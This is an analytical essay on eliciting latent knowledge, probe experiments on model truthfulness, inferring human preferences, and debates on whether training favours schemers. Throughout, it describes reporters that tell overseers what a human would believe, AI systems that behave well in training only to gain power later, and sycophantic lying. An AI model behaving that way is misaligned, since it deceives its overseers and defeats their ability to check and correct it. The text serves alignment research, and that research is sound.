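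The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two reporters fit this training data. The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers throughout training, but when someone has stolen the diamond and faked the video, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

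With the coloured digits, more data at first favoured the intended rule because the shortcut made mistakes. The human simulator makes no mistakes in training, so more data of this kind doesn't count against it. Wrong labels even count in its favour, because it predicts people's errors. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong. Marking the wrong ones adds about 0.011 bits per label to the total description length with the translator, and nothing with the simulator. If the translator's own description is 10,000 bits shorter than the simulator's, the added bits cancel that advantage after about 880,000 labels.

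Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside and look for a penalty that breaks the tie in the translator's favour. For each penalty, they try to describe a possible predictor for which it would select a bad reporter, so their counterexamples show that a penalty can fail but not that it probably will.

### When the translator is the longer program

The simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world, including how they draw conclusions from a video, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. A complexity penalty, such as weight decay or early stopping, might therefore favour the translator. Training a separate reporter for a single question could increase the translator's advantage, because it would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need its model of people.

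Let M be the number of bits needed to describe the human model and how to use it. Let d stand for the distance between the predictor's concepts and ours, and T(d) for the bits needed to define our concepts in the predictor's terms. The penalty favours the translator only if

T(d) < M.

M depends on people and is the same for every predictor. T(d) grows with the distance d and has no obvious upper limit. If the predictor has a variable for the diamond's position, the translator only has to check whether that position is inside the vault. If the predictor tracks only atoms or fields, the translator has to define a diamond in those terms, which involves several levels of physics, and T(d) may exceed M.

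Christiano and colleagues make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The imagined people see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects, such as "a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally". The translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the human model grows much more slowly. If an object has 5 million live cells instead of 5, the human model needs about 20 more bits to record its size, but the translator needs millions of bits to record its pattern if that pattern is irregular. A pattern built from repeated parts would have a shorter description.

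Measured by human description length, the instruction "say whether the diamond is there" is simpler than "say whether a person watching would think the diamond is there", however strange the predictor's concepts are. But a penalty on the reporter's weights also applies to the definitions that the instruction leaves out.

### Does the distance stay small?

Someone who believes in natural abstractions would reply that d stays small. If diamonds, rooms and thieves are natural latents, a capable predictor will have variables for them, and the translator needs little more than pointers to those variables. This reply is stronger here than for the tree photographs, because the predictor has already computed "diamond" and the penalty applies only to the reporter. With the photographs, the penalty applied to the whole computation of "tree" from pixels.

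Christiano and colleagues don't think a predictor is very likely to represent the world purely as atoms, and they expect that kind of mismatch to be relatively easy to translate. A predictor might also use higher-level concepts that people lack, such as principles about how ideas spread that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's computations don't match any abstraction a person would recognise. They point out that language models contain some structures that researchers can recognise and many that they can't. They still find it plausible that AI systems will mostly use familiar concepts, but say nobody knows enough to be confident. The network that adds on five clocks is a mild example of a mismatch, because a few lines of trigonometry can translate it.

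A small distance may not be enough, though, because representing people's beliefs is also useful for a predictor whose world contains people. If it has one variable for where the diamond is and another for where people will think it is, both reporters are short pointers, and the natural-abstraction argument doesn't show which is shorter. Christiano and colleagues mention the risk of finding a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond", and suggest that its connections to other neurons might reveal what it represents.

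### Penalties on how the reporter works

**Computation time.** To interpret a video, the simulator has to find the explanation that a person would think most likely, which can take a lot of computation. The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, so a penalty on computation time might favour it. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even looking up an answer may involve a great many of them, and the human inferences needed in training may be fairly easy to simulate. Harder questions help only if the predictor has worked out the answers. Working out the contents of an encrypted message is prohibitively difficult for a simulator, but the predictor may not have managed it either, and then the translator can't do any better. Developers would need training questions that are hard to answer by simulating people but easy for anyone who knows what happened. Christiano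 and colleagues can't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they think this penalty is more promising than the one on complexity.

The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes, so an honest reporter shouldn't need it. This suggests penalising the reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen rips some time later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has inferred whether people will notice.

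In the counterexample, a more careful thief first tampers with the camera so that nobody can ever find out, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe is therefore settled before what happens to the diamond. A reporter can finish sooner than an honest one by answering "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it.

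**Working with many predictors.** A translator is specific to one predictor. To check for a diamond, it might compare the 38th variable with the 187th, which would produce gibberish in a predictor that used those variables differently. The simulator reads only the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. One could therefore penalise a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. This penalty has a justification in terms of code length, because a reporter that works with few predictors narrows down what its predictor is like, so describing the two together takes fewer bits.

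A simulator can get around this penalty by storing a description of its predictor, spot-checking one detail before each answer, and giving nonsense answers if the detail is wrong. It then works with only that predictor. The description is short if the predictor applies the same few laws of physics to an enormous number of atoms, and T(d) is also large in that case. Such a predictor would also need the atoms' starting arrangement, including that of the atoms that make up people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that these extra bits make the penalty work, but they consider the question open.

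**Inconsistency.** People could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose an action looks harmless to people but makes tampering likely, and the predictor accounts for this. The predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defence of the diamond 1%, so the diamond appears safe about half the time. When it does, people consider the two explanations equally likely, so the simulator reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defence in another 25%. It almost never reports both, although two independent events with these probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator's answers don't show this pattern.

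A dishonest reporter could hide the pattern by adding correlations in the opposite direction. It would first have to find out where people's expectations are wrong. That takes many runs of the predictor, unless a model only slightly larger than the human one reveals the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues say their argument against this penalty is far from conclusive.

### Paying for language only once

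Christiano earlier proposed a way to exploit the computation the two reporters share. Suppose the predictor's model of the world takes a trillion bits and includes a model of people. A simulator can use that model of people, so it adds only 1,000 bits. A translator adds 10,000 bits because it has to specify how words relate to the world, even though the model of people already contains this. A penalty on length then favours the simulator by 9,000 bits.

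In his scheme, the network contains both reporters, and they have to agree on all the training questions. The scheme first specifies both reporters, which takes 11,000 bits, and the half of the world model that leaves out the people. It then fills in the other half at random and keeps only the versions in which the reporters agree. People in a random model almost never use words correctly, so if one version in 2^10,000 passes, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits. The total is a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone.

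This removes the simulator's advantage without giving the translator one. Christiano hoped that adding labels from a more careful process, which catches some of people's usual mistakes, would then favour the translator. The saving also depends on random models of people being no better at language than random translators, and searching for versions that agree is a hard optimisation problem. He thought the details were unlikely to hold up.

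In a related idea from the 2021 report, the reporter describes a concept through known facts about it. If the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks, the reporter can specify a diamond as some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, and leave the exact definition to a search. That takes few bits and is close to how a person would describe a diamond. It is hard to find facts that rule out the human simulator, because people's beliefs about diamonds fit most of the same facts.

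### The length of an explanation

Some researchers have suggested penalising the length of the shortest explanation of a reporter's behaviour instead of the length of its program. The manuals in the previous section only had to describe what a network does, but this kind of explanation also has to show why. The two lengths can be very different. A short program can compute the SHA-512 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the first 2,000 primes, but an explanation of why the hash has that value probably has to include the whole calculation. Still, an explanation, like a program, needn't get longer just because a loop runs more often.

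The hope is that every successful reporter depends on where the diamond really is. An explanation of the translator could stop at the diamond's location, while an explanation of the simulator would also have to cover what the camera shows and what a person believes as a result. But a simulator can start from the predicted video and never use the predictor's representation of the diamond, so its explanation needn't mention that representation.

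Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a similar approach, which compares the reasons why a reporter's answers fit together. People expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes is probably still there after 11. If the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a large weight between them, that weight explains in one step why the translator's answers are consistent. The simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for stories that people would find consistent, which takes longer to explain. But Christiano and colleagues had no definition of a reason, so nobody could train with this penalty yet.

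### Linear probes as very simple reporters

Experiments have tested a much simpler reporter called a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in one layer of a language model by a weight and adds up the results. A linear probe can't contain a model of human reasoning, so restricting reporters to linear probes is a severe penalty on complexity. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews a debate about this restriction. Supporters of the restriction argue that a more complex probe may pick up signals that the model doesn't use. Others reply that complex probes recover more of the available information, and that controls such as randomly shuffled labels can show whether a probe has merely memorised cues.

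Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error if "Bob" did. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the correct answer, and tested them on Bob's, where the two differ.

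They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between probes trained to give Bob's answers (0.53) and probes trained on Alice's correct ones (0.87).

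Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on its training task as a probe on the best layer. This is a crude version of the penalty on late variables, and it worked. Its success in the addition task may be unsurprising, since a model probably computes the true sum before it changes the first digit. But the best method also recovered 86% of the gap in a task where Bob only looks for words such as "not", which a model could detect early on.

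They also tested a probe trained for consistency, so that the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation add up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained without labels on all the questions, including Bob's.

These results show that a simple reporter can find the truth when a model's output is wrong. They don't test the human simulator directly, because Bob's errors follow rules the researchers chose, not what a person would believe. The researchers also used only a light form of fine-tuning on most of the models. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the best method's score fell from 76% to 69%.

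### Newer tests

In later experiments, linear probes could often read the truth from a model's activations, but probes trained on a narrow set of cases often learned something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes trained on cases where the truth always matches the answer the context prescribes, much as the two reporters' answers match in the vault. Such a probe can fail when the two differ, although a probe trained to predict the truth in mixed contexts scored a perfect 1.000 on the same activations.

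*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 for probes tested on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on other kinds of data failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Of these tests, this is the closest to the human simulator. Probes trained on one special kind of lying scored about 0.28 on five other types of truth, which is worse than guessing. Training on all the kinds together gave high scores throughout, so a single simple probe that fits them all exists, but simplicity alone didn't select it when the training data were narrow.

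In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes generally failed to transfer between tasks, even when an L1 penalty made their weights sparser.

The best evidence for the natural-abstraction side comes from comparing models of different sizes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes still worked on negated statements. They failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe also mattered less in more capable models. This fits the idea that the distance d shrinks as models improve, at least for simple facts that people can check.

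*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also looks for the truth, but without being given any labels. Its method chooses the answers that a model can best predict from one another, subject to simple rules of logic. Since a higher probability means a shorter codeword, this amounts to preferring answers with a short description given what the model has already learned. The method matched training on correct labels on a test of common misconceptions and a test of school mathematics.

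In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are often too easy because no other feature of the data is more salient than truth. When they built datasets with a more salient feature, none of the standard methods they tried worked reliably, and combining several methods helped only partly. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and distrust a plan if any of them reports tampering. These results are some evidence against relying on that approach.

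Another approach is to let the model predict its evaluator's judgement, but change the evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to check one-digit additions for a user. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale where higher values meant more reward for agreeing with a wrong sum. They trained the model with values from 0.5 to 1.5, then set the value to 0. The model then accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the statements. Only six of nine training runs succeeded, and the step beyond the training data was small. Rejecting a wrong sum always earned a reward of 1, so the honest answer already earned more reward during training at every value below 1.

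## Inferring human preferences: the cost of describing the intended goal

A system that acts on people's behalf needs a description of what they want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer one from their behaviour, usually by assuming that people choose what is best for them apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes. Someone who always takes cake over salad may prefer cake, or may care more about health but give in to temptation. To tell these apart, a learner has to infer both what the person wants and how those wants lead to actions.

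Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that favouring simple explanations is not enough to infer human preferences, and that it tends to select explanations nobody would accept.

### Planners and rewards

A person's *policy* π gives the action π(s) that the person takes in each situation s. A *reward function* R assigns a score R(s, a) between −1 and 1 to each action a in each situation s. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's reasoning, good and bad. The pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

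The learner in this setup knows the person's policy π perfectly, so further observation can't help. The policy even includes what the person would say if asked about their wishes, since talking is behaviour too. Every reward function is still possible, because for each one some planner turns it into π. An earlier theorem shows that, whatever an AI system then does, its loss under at least one reward function is half the worst possible loss.

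Three pairs need almost nothing beyond π itself.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the cake eater |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π: 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly this and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π: −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do anything but this and fails every time |
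| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |

All three reproduce π. In any situation s, R_π gives 1 to π(s) and 0 to every other action, so the greedy planner picks π(s). The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest reward, which is also π(s) when the sign of the reward is flipped. The indifferent planner follows π whatever the reward is.

These explanations are useless for helping anyone. An AI system that adopted R_π as its reward would try to keep the person doing exactly the same things, including their mistakes. With −R_π it would try to prevent those actions, and with a reward of zero it would have no reason to do anything.

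### Why the useless pairs are short

Let K(p, R) be the length of the shortest program that outputs both parts of a pair. Take any pair that explains the behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three pairs in the table. If these steps take at most c bits, then

K(useless pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

This holds for every pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour, including the shortest, so all three useless pairs are within c bits of the minimum.

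A similar argument applies to the pair (p, R) that people would find reasonable. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. The reasonable pair and its exact opposite, (−p, −R), therefore explain the behaviour equally well. Their lengths differ by at most c bits, so program length can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from the reverse.

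Both results assume that c is small, which depends on the programming language. In most ordinary languages, finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison, and changing a sign takes even less code. But Mindermann and Armstrong point out that one could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the reasonable pair and all other pairs take extremely long programs. This is the contrived kind of language described in the first section, and designing it would require knowing in advance which pair is reasonable.

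### Is the reasonable pair longer?

The proofs don't rule out that the reasonable pair is just as short as the useless ones. The difference is easier to see with *conditional description length*. Write K(y | x) for the number of bits needed to specify y when the shortest program for x is already available. *From Philosophy to Program Size* gives the rule

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x) + O(1).

Any pair that explains the behaviour also determines π. Up to a constant, the reasonable pair therefore has length K(π) + K(pair | π), while the useless pairs have length K(π). The reasonable pair is longer by about K(pair | π), the number of bits needed to specify it to someone who already knows everything the person would do.

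Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that this number is large, partly because human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. However, π already contains such patterns and lacks only the information about which of them are mistakes.

The evidence about verdicts is more relevant. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change what people say about their own values. A specific verdict therefore contains information about who made it and under what circumstances. Philosophers and economists have also long tried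 and failed to find a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

So the reasonable pair is probably longer, but not necessarily by much. Choosing one of a thousand defensible verdicts takes only 10 bits, or none if any of them would do. Specifying what makes a verdict defensible is the difficult part, and nobody has measured how many bits that takes.

Other measures of complexity have the same problem. An appendix to the 2017 preprint of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers penalizing running time as well as length. The greedy planner doesn't have to run π once for every possible action, as it seems to, because a planner can check whether its reward function was built from π and, if so, run π only once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner comes with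 the simplest reward and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could construct others that divide the bits between planner and reward in any proportion.

Another appendix suggests looking at how a person decides as well as what they do. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and calculate from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to stay in. Examining the program she uses to decide would show which is right. In the first case, it computes her chance of winning from the cards, and she stays in if the chance is above one half. In the second, it computes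 the chance from Bob's manner, and she stays in if it is below one half. This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, so the method needs a reliable way to match a system's variables with human concepts. The natural-abstraction hypothesis, if true, would make that matching easier.

### Counting from what the learner already has

A language model has already learned a great deal about people from their writing, including how they judge one another's mistakes. The relevant quantity for such a model may therefore be K(goal | world model), the extra bits needed to specify a goal given what it has already learned, rather than the bits needed to specify human preferences from scratch.

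*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes this kind of measurement precise. Its reference computer has a second input, q, which contains everything the learner already has, such as a set of pretrained weights. Let M^q(x) be the probability that a random program with access to q prints an output beginning with x. The description length of x is −log₂ M^q(x). The choice of programming language matters less because q can contain interpreters for other languages, and a program only has to specify an interpreter's location in q to use it.

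The paper proves that a learner using M^q predicts almost as well as any rival. Its total error, in bits, exceeds the rival's by at most the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in q, plus a constant. This guarantee about prediction doesn't help choose among the pairs that explain a person's behaviour, because they all predict it equally well. If q contains π, each useless pair takes only a few instructions to describe. The reasonable pair may also become much shorter to describe, because a program could refer to the concept of what thoughtful people would say this person wants. The difference in length could shrink from thousands of bits to dozens, though not necessarily to zero. Deciding to use that concept would also be what Mindermann and Armstrong call a *normative assumption*, which observation alone can't supply.

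Adding concepts to a world model doesn't always make the intended goal shorter to describe. The paper mentions Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book, so directions to a particular book are about as long as the book itself. A pointer to a concept in a world model is short only because the model contains a tiny fraction of the possible concepts.

### A million parameters, or fifty

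Carlsmith discusses *schemers*, AI systems that behave well in training only so that they can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could produce a schemer with a very simple goal. A goal such as following instructions honestly is much more specific. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a network could save by having the simpler goal.

His first estimate is an upper limit on the size of a concept. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters has at least 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty" and uses at most 1% of its parameters for them. That is 10 billion parameters for 10,000 concepts, or at most a million each, so leaving out honesty would save at most a millionth of the model. This calculation limits only the average size, so honesty itself could be larger. It also assumes that parameters can be divided among concepts, although many parameters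 probably serve several concepts at once.

But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to deceive them. Carlsmith therefore considers how many extra parameters it takes to make a concept into a goal once the model has it. If the model has 2^50 concepts, each can have a different 50-bit label, and a goal can point to a concept by its label. At one parameter per bit, that takes 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. A schemer's goal can therefore use at most 50 fewer parameters than the intended goal, if the intended goal's label is of average length and the model's labels are reasonably efficient.

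The figure of 2^50, or about 10^15, is deliberately generous. A model with a trillion parameters can't store that many concepts separately, so most would have to be combinations of basic ones. With 10,000 basic concepts, naming one takes about 13 bits and naming four takes about 53.

A more serious assumption is that the intended goal is a single concept the model already has. "What my developers would approve of" may be such a concept. But if the goal is a particular balance among 1,000 concepts, with 8 bits for the weight of each, describing it takes about 21,000 bits. This is the earlier distinction between what people care about and how much they care about each thing.

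The estimate also assumes that a model has a separate place for its goal. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) doubt this. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans, the system might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It contains a pointer to "low risk of a lawsuit", but it doesn't pursue that goal flexibly. Carlsmith also notes that scheming could need extra machinery, such as reasoning about when to deceive. If that machinery took 51 parameters, it would cancel a saving of 50.

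### Do complex concepts need longer pointers?

Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but it isn't clear why "pursue that" should be longer when "that" refers to wabi-sabi. It could be longer if the model stored its concepts in order of size, smallest first. If pleasure were number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355, the numbers would take 4 and 17 bits. Carlsmith doesn't find this convincing, since nothing shows that networks store concepts this way.

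Coding theory suggests a different order. In the horse-race code of the first section, the most likely winners had the shortest codewords. *Algorithmic information and simplicity in statistical physics* shows that programs that pick out an item from a list with known probabilities can't be shorter, on average, than the codewords of the best such code. The length of a codeword in that code depends on the item's probability, not its complexity. "Honesty" could therefore have a shorter pointer than "hydrogen" if the model uses it more often.

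Weight penalties could rank goals in yet another order. Suppose each concept is represented by one unit in a network, and a single connection from that unit to the units that choose actions makes the concept the goal. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights is then the same for every concept. An L2 penalty is smaller for a concept with a stronger signal, which needs a smaller weight, like the brighter pixel in the shortcut experiment. Neither penalty depends on the concept's complexity, unless complex concepts happen to have weaker signals.

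So we have little reason to expect a goal with a simple concept to be easier to adopt. Carlsmith adds that goals whose concepts are prominent in training might be easier to adopt, which would favour the intended goal. It would also favour reward as a goal, since reward is prominent in training too.

### An argument that networks must overfit

Belrose and Pope object to this style of argument by parodying it. In the parody, a network that overfits can compute something very simple outside its training data, such as a constant, while a network that generalises has to compute something complex there. Overfitting is therefore simpler, so training should prefer it. Since networks usually generalise, Belrose and Pope conclude that one should reject arguments of this form, including the argument that schemers have simpler goals.

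They offer a similar parody of arguments that count possibilities. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of possible functions has about 430 million digits. Requiring a function to fit the examples removes only about 4,300 of those digits, and almost all the remaining functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If we judged by this count alone, we would wrongly expect the network to fail to learn addition.

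In a comment under the essay, Hubinger replies that such counts don't yield a well-defined mathematical object, because they don't specify how much weight each possibility should get. Carlsmith makes a related point about the simplicity parody, saying that fitting the examples and then switching to a constant doesn't seem simple to him.

Program length supports him, because a program that adds correctly on the 992 training problems and outputs 0 otherwise must specify which problems those are. If someone chose them at random, this takes about 17,900 bits, while `a+b` takes 24 at 8 bits per character. The parody counts only what the network does outside the training data, so its premise is false under this measure. A schemer doesn't need such a list, since it can pursue the same goal in training and afterwards. The parody therefore doesn't refute arguments based on program length, but it shows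 how easily an argument goes wrong when the measure is unstated.

Hubinger's own version gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n) and adds up the weights of all programs of a given type. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits. Suppose a schemer needs 20 bits to specify that its goal is long-term and 25 more to specify which goal, and that any choice of those 25 bits works. Each schemer is then 15 bits longer than the intended solution, but there are 2^25 of them. Their combined weight is 2^25 · 2^(−45) = 2^(−20), about a thousand times that of the intended goal. Belrose answers that this weighting already strongly favors short programs, and that there is no evidence that neural networks do the same. This objection is fair because the experiments with random network weights found a similar preference only in some networks and only for small Boolean functions.

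### How much a few bits can decide

Under Hubinger's weighting, a goal that is 50 bits simpler than another is about 10^15 times as probable, and one that is 7 bits simpler is 128 times as probable. Carlsmith treats the same 50 bits as negligible because saving them frees up almost none of the network's capacity. These views are compatible because Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

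Training data can easily outweigh such a difference if the goals lead to different behaviour. As with the colour shortcut, errors add to a rival goal's total description length. If each error adds 1 bit, 50 errors cancel an advantage of 50 bits. But no training example counts against a schemer that behaves perfectly in training, or distinguishes between the pairs that explain the same policy. In those cases, a learner that really minimised description length would choose the shorter description, even if it was only a few bits shorter.

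Ordinary training is probably not that exact. Spread over a trillion tokens of training text, 50 bits come to 0.00000000005 bits per token, and the order in which the network learned things could easily matter more. Carlsmith, who is sceptical of such predictions, points out that if training did search for the simplest goal regardless of its path, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up maximising hydrogen because hydrogen was the easiest thing to specify.

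It is also hard to tell which goal has the shorter description when the difference is only about 50 bits. Translating between two programming languages can change a program's length by thousands of bits, and the formula that links weight norms to program length is too imprecise to detect a difference of 50. Developers therefore can't count on a penalty to favour the intended goal by such a small margin. They have more control over the training examples. If they can find 50 situations in which the intended goal and a rival lead to different behaviour, those examples could count for as much as the whole pointer.
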